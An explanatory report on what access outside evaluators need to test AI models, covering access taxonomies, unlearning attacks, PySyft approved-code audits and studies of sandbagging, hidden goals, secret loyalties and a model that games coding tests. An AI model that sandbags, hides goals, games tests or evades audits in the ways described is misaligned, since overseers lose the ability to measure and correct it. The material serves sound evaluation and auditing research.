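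Keeping the weights on the server isn't enough to keep them secret. Suppose an interface returns both the activations x that enter a layer and their products with the layer's weights, y = Wx. If each x has n numbers, then after n suitably different inputs a user can put the activations into a square matrix X and the products into a matrix Y, and compute W = YX⁻¹. So a developer may reasonably refuse some requests that don't ask for weights. But Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe. They conclude that banning the sharing of weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, and suggest letting the developer object to particular requests and having somebody adjudicate.

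In 2024 they described designing interfaces that are at once comprehensive, flexible and secure as an open research problem. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Apart from fine-tuning, *de facto* white-box access was therefore still mostly a proposal.

### Where the classifications disagree

Researchers have sorted these forms of access in different ways. Bucknall and Trager use five categories, which they treat as separate permissions rather than as steps:

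- Sampling covers basic queries, logits and probabilities, and the choice of sampling settings.
- Fine-tuning covers supervised training, training with a custom loss and reinforcement learning.
- Inspecting means viewing parameters, activations, gradients or the values that pass between layers, or running calculations on them.
- Modifying means changing parameters, activations or the values between layers while the model runs.
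- Meta covers what surrounds the model: its training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and information about its architecture and training.

The meta category matters because evaluators can misread results without it. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had fine-tuned it with human feedback. After publication, the author learned from several sources that the assumption was wrong, which made the explanation irrelevant.

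Charnock and colleagues use three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information and time. At AL1, the evaluator can query the model before release, including helpful-only versions and snapshots from training, see the raw chain of thought, and switch the classifiers on or off. AL2 adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, the classifiers' responses and unfiltered fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, and fine-tuning with a custom loss. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the result. They think AL2 is already feasible, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining ones. They regard it as the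 current state of the art, since companies have previously offered outsiders fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities.

The schemes use the same words for different things:

| Form of access | Bucknall and Trager | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic queries | Sampling | Black-box | Black-box, AL1 | AL1 |
| Helpful-only version | Meta | Not listed | Black-box, AL1 | Not listed |
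| Raw chain of thought | Not listed | Not listed | Black-box, AL1 | AL2 |
| Log-probabilities | Sampling | Grey-box | Grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning with a custom loss | Fine-tuning | White-box | White-box, AL3 | Not separated |
| Activations | Inspecting | Grey-box in part, white-box in full | Grey-box in part, white-box in full; AL3 | AL2 in part, AL3 in full |
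| Gradients | Inspecting | White-box | White-box, AL3 | AL3 |
| Altering activations | Modifying | White-box | White-box, AL3 | AL3 |
| The weights themselves | Inspecting, modifying | White-box | Not listed | AL3 |

Fine-tuning is the most confusing case. Charnock and colleagues adopt the definition of white-box access as full access, including the ability to fine-tune, but their table lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. The two would be consistent if only fine-tuning with a custom loss counted as white-box, but their definition doesn't make that distinction. The table also lists logits and activations as grey-box, but AL2, the access level they call grey-box, omits both.

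The term AL3 can cause a more serious misunderstanding. Hurel and colleagues say they draw on the levels of Charnock and colleagues, but their AL3 includes the weights, while the original AL3 lists activations, gradients and other functions and doesn't mention handing over the weights. A developer who agrees to "AL3" may therefore be agreeing to hand over the model, depending on which paper's definition applies.

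Kembery and colleagues propose an alternative to such labels that divides access into three parts. Model aspects are the things a developer could share, such as weights, outputs or training data. Access styles are the ways someone may use an aspect, such as sampling from it, inspecting it or modifying it. Access groups are the people given access, such as government institutes, trusted auditors or the public. A request in these terms might read: "two named members of the evaluator's staff may run an approved probe on the activations of the helpful-only version and receive its result for each question." Although longer than "grey-box access", this wording makes clear to both sides what is permitted.

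They also criticise the idea of a single spectrum of access, and their criticism applies to the ladder too. A single spectrum implies that each step adds a similar amount, whatever the model and the field. It also implies that the steps are separate, but users can sometimes learn about one part of a model through access to another. The ladder is a useful order for considering options, but an evaluator may need a high rung and not some of the lower ones.

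### Three questions about the 400 questions

Suppose the safeguarded version refuses 310 of an evaluator's 400 questions. To find out whether the model knows the answers, the evaluator needs the helpful-only version with the classifiers off, which gets 143 right. With four options per question, guessing would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼ × ¾), or about 8.7. A score of 143 is about five standard deviations higher, so the model certainly knows something. If it knows k answers and guesses evenly on the rest, then k + (400 − k)/4 = 143, which gives a k of about 57. Log-probabilities would show how often the model, when wrong, gave the correct option almost as much probability as the one it chose. Plain queries are enough to show that the model knows the answers if the score is high, but they don't explain a low score.

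The evaluator may also want to know whether the model would give more of the answers if somebody retrained it. Testing this requires fine-tuning, but the evaluator shouldn't train the model on the 400 questions, because it would learn the key. The evaluator can train a copy on a few hundred other biology questions that contain none of the same facts and then repeat the test. Suppose the score rises to 240, which by the same formula means that the model knows about 187 answers. The training data didn't contain those answers, so the model must have already known most of them or been able to work them out. Bucknall and Trager say that fine-tuning matters for evaluation because it can extract what a model learned earlier. The evaluator could also give both versions harmless questions in the same format. If that score rises as much, the training probably made the model better at such tests in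 general. In either case, anyone with the same fine-tuning access could get the same result.

It is harder to find out whether the model is sandbagging, which means hiding what it knows by deliberately doing badly on a test. One sign is a score far below chance, which the evaluator can check for without deeper access. A score of 70 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below what guessing gives, and a model can't avoid the right answers that reliably unless it knows many of them. But a model that hid its knowledge by answering at random would score about 100 and look ignorant. The chain of thought might reveal a decision to fail, if the model writes it down. Fine-tuning might bring out the knowledge, but a jump from 143 to 240 doesn't show whether the model was hiding the answers before or the original prompts were poor.

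To look for the reason, the evaluator needs activations. It could take easy questions that the model reliably answers, instruct the model to get half of them wrong, and train a probe to tell deliberate errors from honest answers. It would then run the probe on the 400 questions. Charnock and colleagues note that probes of this kind may help to identify sandbagging. A probe trained on instructed errors may miss deliberate errors that the model makes without instruction, so a negative result is weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. If the probe does detect signs of deliberate errors, the evaluator can move to the next level of access and suppress the pattern it detected. If the right answers then appear, there is good reason to think the model was withholding them.

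### Finding the lowest sufficient rung

An evaluator can choose its access by working through these steps:

1. Write down the claim that the test should support, and for whom. "Customers can't get these answers from the product" and "nobody can get these answers from the model" need different access.
2. Match the access that the people of concern will have. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the evaluator needs to fine-tune it too, as the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, recommends.
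3. Start with queries to a version without safeguards, and list the possible explanations of a reassuring result, such as ignorance, refusal, bad prompts and sandbagging.
4. For each explanation, find the lowest rung on which it would look different from the others. Refusals show up in the text, while sandbagging may need activations.
5. Ask for the result of a calculation instead of the values behind it wherever that will do, for example a probe's verdict instead of the activations.
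6. Agree before the test which results will entitle the evaluator to go higher, so that it doesn't have to negotiate while its time runs out.

The evaluator may still start too low. These signs suggest that it did, and what to ask for:

- Many replies are refusals, or a filter cuts them off. The evaluator needs the version without safeguards.
- The score changes a lot with the wording of the prompt. The evaluator hasn't found the model's limit and should ask for log-probabilities or fine-tuning.
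- The margin of error includes the threshold that would change the release decision. More samples may be enough, and log-probabilities would need fewer of them.
- The model fails easy questions and passes harder ones on the same subject, or scores well below chance. The evaluator should look for sandbagging.
- The developer's internal tests found a capability that the evaluator's test missed. The developer probably had deeper access, and the evaluator should ask for the same.
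- After release, users get the model to do something that the evaluator reported it couldn't. By then it is too late for the first decision, but the next evaluation should start higher.

If the developer won't grant deeper access, the evaluator can still publish a narrower claim. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. For example, an evaluator could soundly report that "the helpful-only version answered 143 of 400 questions, and we could not fine-tune it," but would need deeper access to conclude that "the model lacks this knowledge."

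## What deeper access has been shown to add

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because auditors who can only query a model cannot use gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning or most interpretability tools. Such auditors may still find the same problems by other means, and Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models, including handwritten ones, are competitive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* left open the question of when an auditor needs more than queries.

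Researchers have tested what deeper access adds by training models with a known flaw and comparing how often auditors find it with different tools. Fine-tuning has elicited knowledge that prompts could not. At uncovering hidden goals and secrets, good prompting has mostly matched or beaten tools that analyze a model's internals.

### What researchers used in 2023

Before these experiments, the best evidence came from the kinds of model access researchers had used. In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers, 30 from five AI organisations and 36 that cited them, and recorded how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

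| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Model with public weights | Several of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations, and none were alignment or interpretability papers. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, who thought sampling was enough for many evaluations because most evaluations at the time measured behaviour. One interviewee saw plenty of "low-hanging fruit" left in testing inputs and outputs. Others pointed out that statistically significant results could take more queries than an academic budget allows.

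Only one of the 18 academic papers studied an in-house model, compared with 26 of the 37 company papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access limited which projects they took on. Researchers who can't get deeper access will tend to choose questions they can answer with queries. The finding that sampling was enough for most evaluations therefore describes the evaluations researchers ran in 2023 with the access they had, and can't show what those evaluations missed. Bucknall and Trager warned that it might not hold for future models.

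### Knowledge that a model has but does not show

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the case of the 400 biology questions, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which gets 70% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and saved versions from different stages. These and one published model gave them 65 versions to attack. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights, some by fine-tuning.

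The table gives the scores on the biology test for the original model and for the best version from three of the unlearning methods:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

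Random guessing scores about 25%. An evaluator who could only write prompts would conclude that the second model had lost its knowledge of hazardous biology, but fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied its own prompting method, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions.

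The fine-tuning results suggest that most of the biology knowledge was still in the model after unlearning. Some of the training texts were biology papers, so fine-tuning could in principle have taught the model the biology again, but the attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, and so little text can hardly have taught the model that much. The last model in the table resisted fine-tuning, but unlearning had badly damaged its ability to write fluently.

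In the first row, where nobody had tried to suppress the knowledge, the best prompt attack did slightly better than the best attack on the model's internals. Deeper access helped when something kept the model's knowledge out of its answers. An evaluator often can't tell in advance whether that is the case, especially if the developer doesn't say how it trained the model.

The comparison probably understates what an evaluator with queries alone would miss, because two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to choose their wording. However, every version came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently. Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could help assess a model that customers will only prompt. Adding the tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst prompt attack modestly improved the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83.

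### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags is a harder case, because it may be built or trained to look ignorant. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

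In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could prompt the models and train probes on their activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three honest models, and the only model it would have deployed was a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model. The probes did somewhat better than prompting, but they also reacted to one model's harmless habit of using double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Black-box methods therefore failed, and so, in part, did access to activations.

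In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers to the test tasks. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance. The blue team used this to catch the sandbagger it had missed, and it cleared one honest model. It also lost confidence in its one correct verdict from the first phase, so it ended with two correct verdicts out of five. The training also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

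An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not mind this ambiguity. The choice of training data matters, however, because training on other tasks, or only against refusals, did not bring the hidden abilities back. For the 400 questions, an evaluator could write a few extra questions of the same kind, with correct answers, and train a copy of the model on those.

Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. They also couldn't estimate how often each method would work, because they had one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial game.

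### Hidden goals and secrets

Prompting has done better than reading activations at uncovering something that a model does or knows but won't admit. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The information was a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A weaker model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. Black-box methods that wrote part of the conversation for the model, such as the beginning of its reply, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Methods that read activations also did better than giving the auditor only the transcript, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, and then its activations contain little to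 find. Neither approach worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

The researchers' first draft made the white-box methods look much better. The training data for two of the models was small and narrow, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the advantage disappeared. The same problem may affect other experiments of this kind, since most of them implant a behaviour with brief training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary a lot with how researchers train in the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

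In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of behaviour and deliberately varied the training. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the three best sets of tools, all black-box, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, which then found the behaviour in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs.

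The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of versions, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on versions that had learned from example conversations, and after stronger training against confession they did slightly worse than plain chat. By chatting, the agent found one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in one of 16 runs. It found the behaviour in eight runs with a tool that breaks activations into readable features and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with the best black-box tools.

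On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. That group may be the most relevant to a capable model that hides its behaviour well, so the success of prompting on the other versions is limited evidence that it would work on such a model.

Whether internal access helps seems to depend on how honestly the model explains itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this directly with 720 small models. Each had learned a hidden rule that looked at between one and four of ten listed facts and gave a yes or no, for example whether to buy a car. They trained some of the models to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict its other answers. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly,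 with a margin of error of about two points:

| What the agent received | Truthful explanations | No trained explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten answers and the model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Ten answers and the best gradient-based scores | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Ten answers and features read from activations | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

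Asking the model worked best when it was truthful. When it lied, relying on its answers was slightly worse than ignoring them, and only gradients gave a reliable improvement. Activation-based tools added nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients reflected whether a fact affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which fact it was.

They also proved a limit on what internal access can add. If the internal signal carries information I about the model's next answer, beyond what the transcript and the model's explanations give, it can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2). If I is zero, no white-box tool can help, and if I is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain is at most ten percentage points. A good prompt can make a white-box tool redundant by eliciting the same information in words. An experiment that compares white-box tools only with weak prompting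 may therefore credit the tools with a gain that better prompting would also have produced.

In these studies, "black-box" access often includes more than an ordinary customer gets. For instance, some interfaces don't let users write the start of the model's reply, and an evaluator may have to ask for that permission to use the methods that performed best in these comparisons.

### Rare answers and log-probabilities

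The value of log-probabilities is easier to work out, because it follows from statistics. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a dangerous question with probability p = 0.001. One user is unlikely to see it, but someone who asks a few thousand times probably will. If an evaluator samples n replies and counts the correct ones, the relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − p)/(pn)). Getting this down to 10% takes

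n = (1 − p)/(p × 0.01) = 0.999/0.00001 = 99,900 replies.

At about 100,000 replies per question, the evaluator would need about 40 million replies for all 400 questions. If the correct answer appears on average once in 1,000 replies, an evaluator who collects only 1,000 replies to a question still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, one pass through the model gives its probability directly. If it is a longer fixed phrase, the evaluator can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

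The interface has to return the scores users need. Bucknall and Trager distinguish between letting users name the tokens whose scores they want and returning scores for only the most likely tokens. With the second kind of access, an answer with a probability of 0.001 may be left out.

The shortcut mostly fails when the model reasons at length before it answers, because many paths can lead to the answer and one pass gives only q, the probability of the correct answer after one particular piece of reasoning. How many pieces the evaluator has to sample depends on how much q varies between them. The variance of a single counted reply splits into two parts:

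p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

The first part is the randomness left in the answer once the reasoning is fixed, and log-probabilities remove it. The second part is the variation between one piece of reasoning and another, and it stays. Three cases with the same overall probability of 0.001 show how much this matters:

- If q is 0.001 whatever the reasoning, Var(q) is zero and one pass is enough.
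- If q is 0.002 after half of the possible reasoning and zero after the rest, Var(q) is 0.000001 and 100 samples give the 10% precision.
- If one piece of reasoning in a thousand always leads to the correct answer and the rest never do, Var(q) equals p(1 − p) and the evaluator needs 99,900 samples again.

Models that reason in writing before answering tend towards the third case, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time they state it. Log-probabilities are therefore most useful for short answers without reasoning, but an evaluator who turns reasoning off to get them may be measuring a weaker model than the one people will use.

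They also don't protect against a model trained to deceive. The red team in the sandbagging game trained one of its models to match the weaker model's whole probability distribution, so its scores should have looked much like those of a model that didn't know the answer.

### Access, time, skill and information

Evaluators with deeper access often also have more time, better tools or more knowledge of the model, and these can matter more than the access. AuditBench isolates the effect of skill fairly well. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the special black-box methods, it scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with plain chat. When a second model wrote the prompts, with the same access, those methods scored at least 51.6%. That gain of about 17 to 23 percentage points was much larger than the seven points that white-box tools added on the easiest models.

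Investigators' lack of skill may also explain some of the poor white-box results. One model in AuditBench cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The tool for reading its activations pointed to the format of programming tests, but the investigating agent kept asking general coding questions and didn't find the cheating. A better investigator might have followed the clue. But more effort does not always help. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on their best gradient method, and the gain was only one or two percentage points.

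In the sandbagging game, the blue team ran out of time before it could fine-tune any model on the hacking test, the only test where the second sandbagger underperformed. Later analysis suggested that this fine-tuning would have exposed the sandbagger. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours with the same five models as well as training access, so its small improvement can't be attributed to training access alone.

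In an earlier, more successful game, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective, and three did, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of each team's access from that of its skill or luck.

Information about a model can greatly change what an audit finds, even when access stays the same. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests of five black-box techniques on models that secretly served a particular party in specific circumstances. The techniques detected nothing when the auditors didn't know whom the models served, even if they knew the circumstances. Once the auditors were told both, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 70% of test conversations with these models. However, an ordinary model without the loyalty also gave loyal-looking replies in up to 70% of conversations, so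 the information made the behaviour easier to find but also made auditors more likely to see it in a model that didn't have it.

A real evaluator won't get that kind of hint from a developer that doesn't know about the loyalty or wants to hide it. But developers can still supply a lot that saves evaluators time. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs carefully chosen settings, which can take weeks or months of testing to find, and that the developer already has them. An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune but doesn't have those settings might get a weak result and mistake it for a limit of the model.

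Training data can help researchers work out where a model's behaviour came from. One researcher interviewed by Bucknall and Trager studied how fine-tuning with human feedback changes behaviour that it didn't target. Without the data, this researcher couldn't tell whether a worrying behaviour came from the training examples or from the model's own generalisation. Eight of the 12 interviewees raised the lack of such information about models. The sandbagging game didn't test how much training data would have helped, because its rules kept the blue team from seeing any.

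## Running an approved computation on a model that stays with its owner

Under the *de facto* white-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed, the developer checks the evaluator's program, runs it on the real model and returns only the agreed result. The same procedure suits training data and other private records, and government statistics offices have long used a similar one. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers in the United States. A researcher with special sworn status enters a secure building without any electronic devices and writes an analysis on a computer there. If the code passes review, an employee later runs it and sends the researcher the output.

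PySyft, OpenMined's software library, lets researchers run approved computations remotely while the model or data stays with its owner. Owners have used it for platform logs, a training dataset and, in the 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a small language model.

### From the mock to the result

The owner is whoever holds the model or dataset, and the procedure runs as follows:

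1. The owner sets up a server and loads two versions of each asset, the real one and a mock, which has the same structure but made-up values. It adds a description and the name of someone to contact.
2. The evaluator opens an account, reads the description and downloads the mock. Anyone who tries to open the real data gets a notice refusing permission, as an example in OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* shows.
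3. The evaluator writes code and tests it on the mock. It can do this on its own computer or on the owner's server, where PySyft substitutes the mock until the owner approves the code.
4. The evaluator submits the code with a description of the project.
5. The owner reads the code, tries it on the mock and asks for changes if necessary. It then approves or denies the request.
6. The code runs on the real asset, and the evaluator downloads the result.

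| Stage | What the evaluator sees | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Description and mock | The description and the mock | Everything on the server |
| Writing code | Results on the mock | Nothing, if the evaluator works on its own computer |
| Request | Whether it is pending, approved or denied | The code, its stated purpose, and the requester's name and institution |
| Run | Nothing | The code running and its result |
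| Release | The agreed result | The same result |

OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes two limits that the software enforces on approved code. The code can run only on the asset named in the request, and only as many times as agreed, often once. An owner who wants to release only aggregate results, or to cap the total leakage, has to program that rule itself. In the strictest configuration, an air gap separates the server that outsiders can reach from the one with the private data. An employee carries approved material across, and employees review every line of code before it runs.

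In OpenMined's *Part 4*, its tutorial chapter on reviewing requests, the owner runs the code on the real data before approving the request, so it can still refuse after seeing the result. The 2023 tutorial gives the owner even more control. The owner runs the function itself and deposits a result for the evaluator to collect, but the evaluator gets no evidence that the code produced that result. OpenMined acknowledges that in this simplest setup the evaluator also has to trust that the assets are genuine. Proving that they are requires attestation or something similar.

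### Compared with a menu and a copy

A developer could instead offer a fixed set of functions, such as "return the log-probabilities" or "fine-tune on this file", or send the evaluator a copy of the model.

| | Fixed menu | Copy | Approved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Only questions that the functions can answer | Any test the evaluator has the hardware and skill for | Any test that the evaluator can write as a program |
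| Review effort | High when the developer designs a function, low afterwards | One decision, which the developer can't reverse | Somebody reads every request |
| What the developer exposes | The functions' outputs, which can add up | Everything in the copy | The mock and each released result |
| What the evaluator exposes | Its queries | Nothing | Its code and, without further protection, its questions |

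OpenMined concedes that a menu scales better when many researchers ask the same kinds of question. When their questions differ, the developer needs engineers to keep adding functions. OpenMined's entry in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques warns that the developer could also turn down an inconvenient audit by saying that the new function would cost too much. The same entry notes that, secrecy aside, an evaluator given a copy of the model may need a lot of computing power and engineering time to get it running, and the copy may come to differ from the version that customers use.

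A menu is enough for plain queries with the 400 questions, where reviewing a script would add work but no information. Approved code is worth the extra work for tests the menu wasn't designed for, such as an unusual probe or a search through training data. A developer can also combine the two by adding a function to the menu when it keeps approving nearly the same script.

### A search through private training data

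In the demonstration by EleutherAI and OpenMined, the evaluator wanted to know whether a language model's training data contained material on specific biological agents. The partners used the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. Most of the dataset's more than 200,000 documents were ordinary web text, and some came from a non-public collection that the UK's AI Safety Institute supplied because its documents often mentioned these agents.

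The evaluator wrote a keyword search against the mock and submitted it. The search used TF-IDF, which scores a document higher the more often it contains a search term and gives rare terms more weight than common ones. EleutherAI approved the code, ran it, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged, and released a summary but not the documents.

| Term searched for | Recall | Precision | Part of the dataset that the search returned |
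|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |
| Subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. For RSV, 0.03% is about 60 documents, of which about 7 concerned the virus, and the search missed another 4 or so. (The three percentages add up to more than 60 documents, perhaps because some turned up in more than one search.)

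OpenMined's stated aim was to find out whether an evaluator could do such a test without read access to the data, and the demonstration showed that it could. The partners only wanted a yes or no for each agent, which a mediocre search can provide if there are enough relevant documents. If the influenza search missed each relevant document independently with probability 0.43, it would miss five out of five only about 1.5% of the time. But the misses weren't independent, because many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. A search can overlook a whole category of text, so a "no" is much weaker evidence than a "yes".

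The partners could calculate recall only because they knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know this in a real audit, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well a method works on their own data before they submit it. In the demonstration, the evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI had run the search on the promised data. The partners left verifying this to future work, along with extending the method to a model's weights, activations and gradients.

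### LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The largest deployments involved social media platforms and came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after a terrorist attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019 and broadcast the killings live. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that four outside researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, queried records of 70 million feed rankings at LinkedIn and 10 million recommendations at the French video site Dailymotion. LinkedIn protected its answers with differential privacy, while Dailymotion's staff approved each query by hand. (OpenMined's entry for the UK government says that both used differential privacy.) The researchers found that the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations from Dailymotion's main algorithm, compared with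 25% for the equivalent share at LinkedIn. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the researchers avoided the legal liability they usually take on, since they never saw the underlying data. These results show that companies will let outsiders run code on sensitive records. They are weaker evidence about access to models, because the researchers analysed logs of past recommendations and did not run the algorithms.

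### The 400 questions as a submitted script

Suppose the developer lists its unreleased model in a version without safeguards, and provides a small public model as the mock. The evaluator submits this function, with the questions in a separate file:

```python
def biology_test(model, questions):
    counts = {"right": 0, "wrong": 0, "refused": 0, "unreadable": 0}
    for q in questions:
        reply = model.generate(q["text"], temperature=0, max_tokens=2000)
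        answer = read_answer(reply)   # "A" to "D", "refused" or None
        if answer is None:
            counts["unreadable"] += 1
        elif answer == "refused":
            counts["refused"] += 1
        elif answer == q["key"]:
            counts["right"] += 1
        else:
            counts["wrong"] += 1
    return counts
```

In the basic procedure the developer could open the question file, and hiding it requires a secure enclave or a similar tool. The reviewer checks that:

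- the request names the agreed version of the model and allows one run;
- the cost is acceptable, at most 400 replies of 2,000 tokens, or 800,000 tokens;
- the code, including `read_answer` and any libraries it uses, opens no network connection and reads no other files;
- the function returns four whole numbers and nothing else;
- the run on the mock gives counts that add up to 400.

The released result might be 143 right, 231 wrong, 4 refused and 22 unreadable. Unlike a bare score of 143, these counts show the evaluator that refusals hardly matter and that the 22 unreadable replies could raise the score to at most 165. If that difference would affect its conclusion, the evaluator can submit a better version of `read_answer`. It still can't see why the model got 231 questions wrong.

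### What goes wrong and how to notice

Waiting is likely to be the most common complaint. OpenMined concedes on its *PySyft* page that researchers wait for code reviews and owners spend time on them. If each review takes two days, five rounds of revision use up a ten-day testing window before anyone has analysed a result. OpenMined's remedy is to approve some requests automatically. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) already described policies that could approve or deny requests for the owner, and Wagh and colleagues let a language model apply the owner's written policy to new requests. A developer may hesitate to use automatic review for an unsafeguarded model, since a carefully worded request might fool it.

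Slow review can also hide a refusal. OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)* describes a field for an owner's reason for denying a request but no deadline for answering, and a pending request looks the same whether the owner is busy or unwilling. PySyft logs when each request arrived and when its status changed, so if harmless requests clear in a day and ones that might embarrass the developer stay pending for weeks, the pattern will be visible in the log. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that owners could refuse any question in the deployments so far, and they want legislation as a backstop. Their example is a proposed US law that would require social media companies to open internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation has vetted. Without such a law, the two sides can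 agree on a deadline and have the developer approve the code based only on the mock run, before it knows the real score.

A script can also carry secrets out in its result. The four counts above always add up to 400, so there are about 10.8 million possible results, or roughly 23 bits of information. If the function also returned an "average confidence" with 16 decimal places, that number could hold about 50 bits. Fifty bits is far too little to steal the weights, but plenty to encode the number of layers and their width, which developers try to keep secret. Warning signs include long decimals, free text, and code that the reviewer can't follow. A script could also behave differently on the real model than on the mock, so the reviewer has to check the format of the real result. Rounding helps, but limiting what many results reveal together is a separate problem.

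Isolation protects against code that tries to send data out directly. PyPI's *Syft-client* describes a newer OpenMined package that passes requests through Google Drive and runs each job in a "sandboxed" Python virtual environment. A virtual environment on its own separates software packages but doesn't block network connections, so a developer with valuable weights would need stronger isolation.

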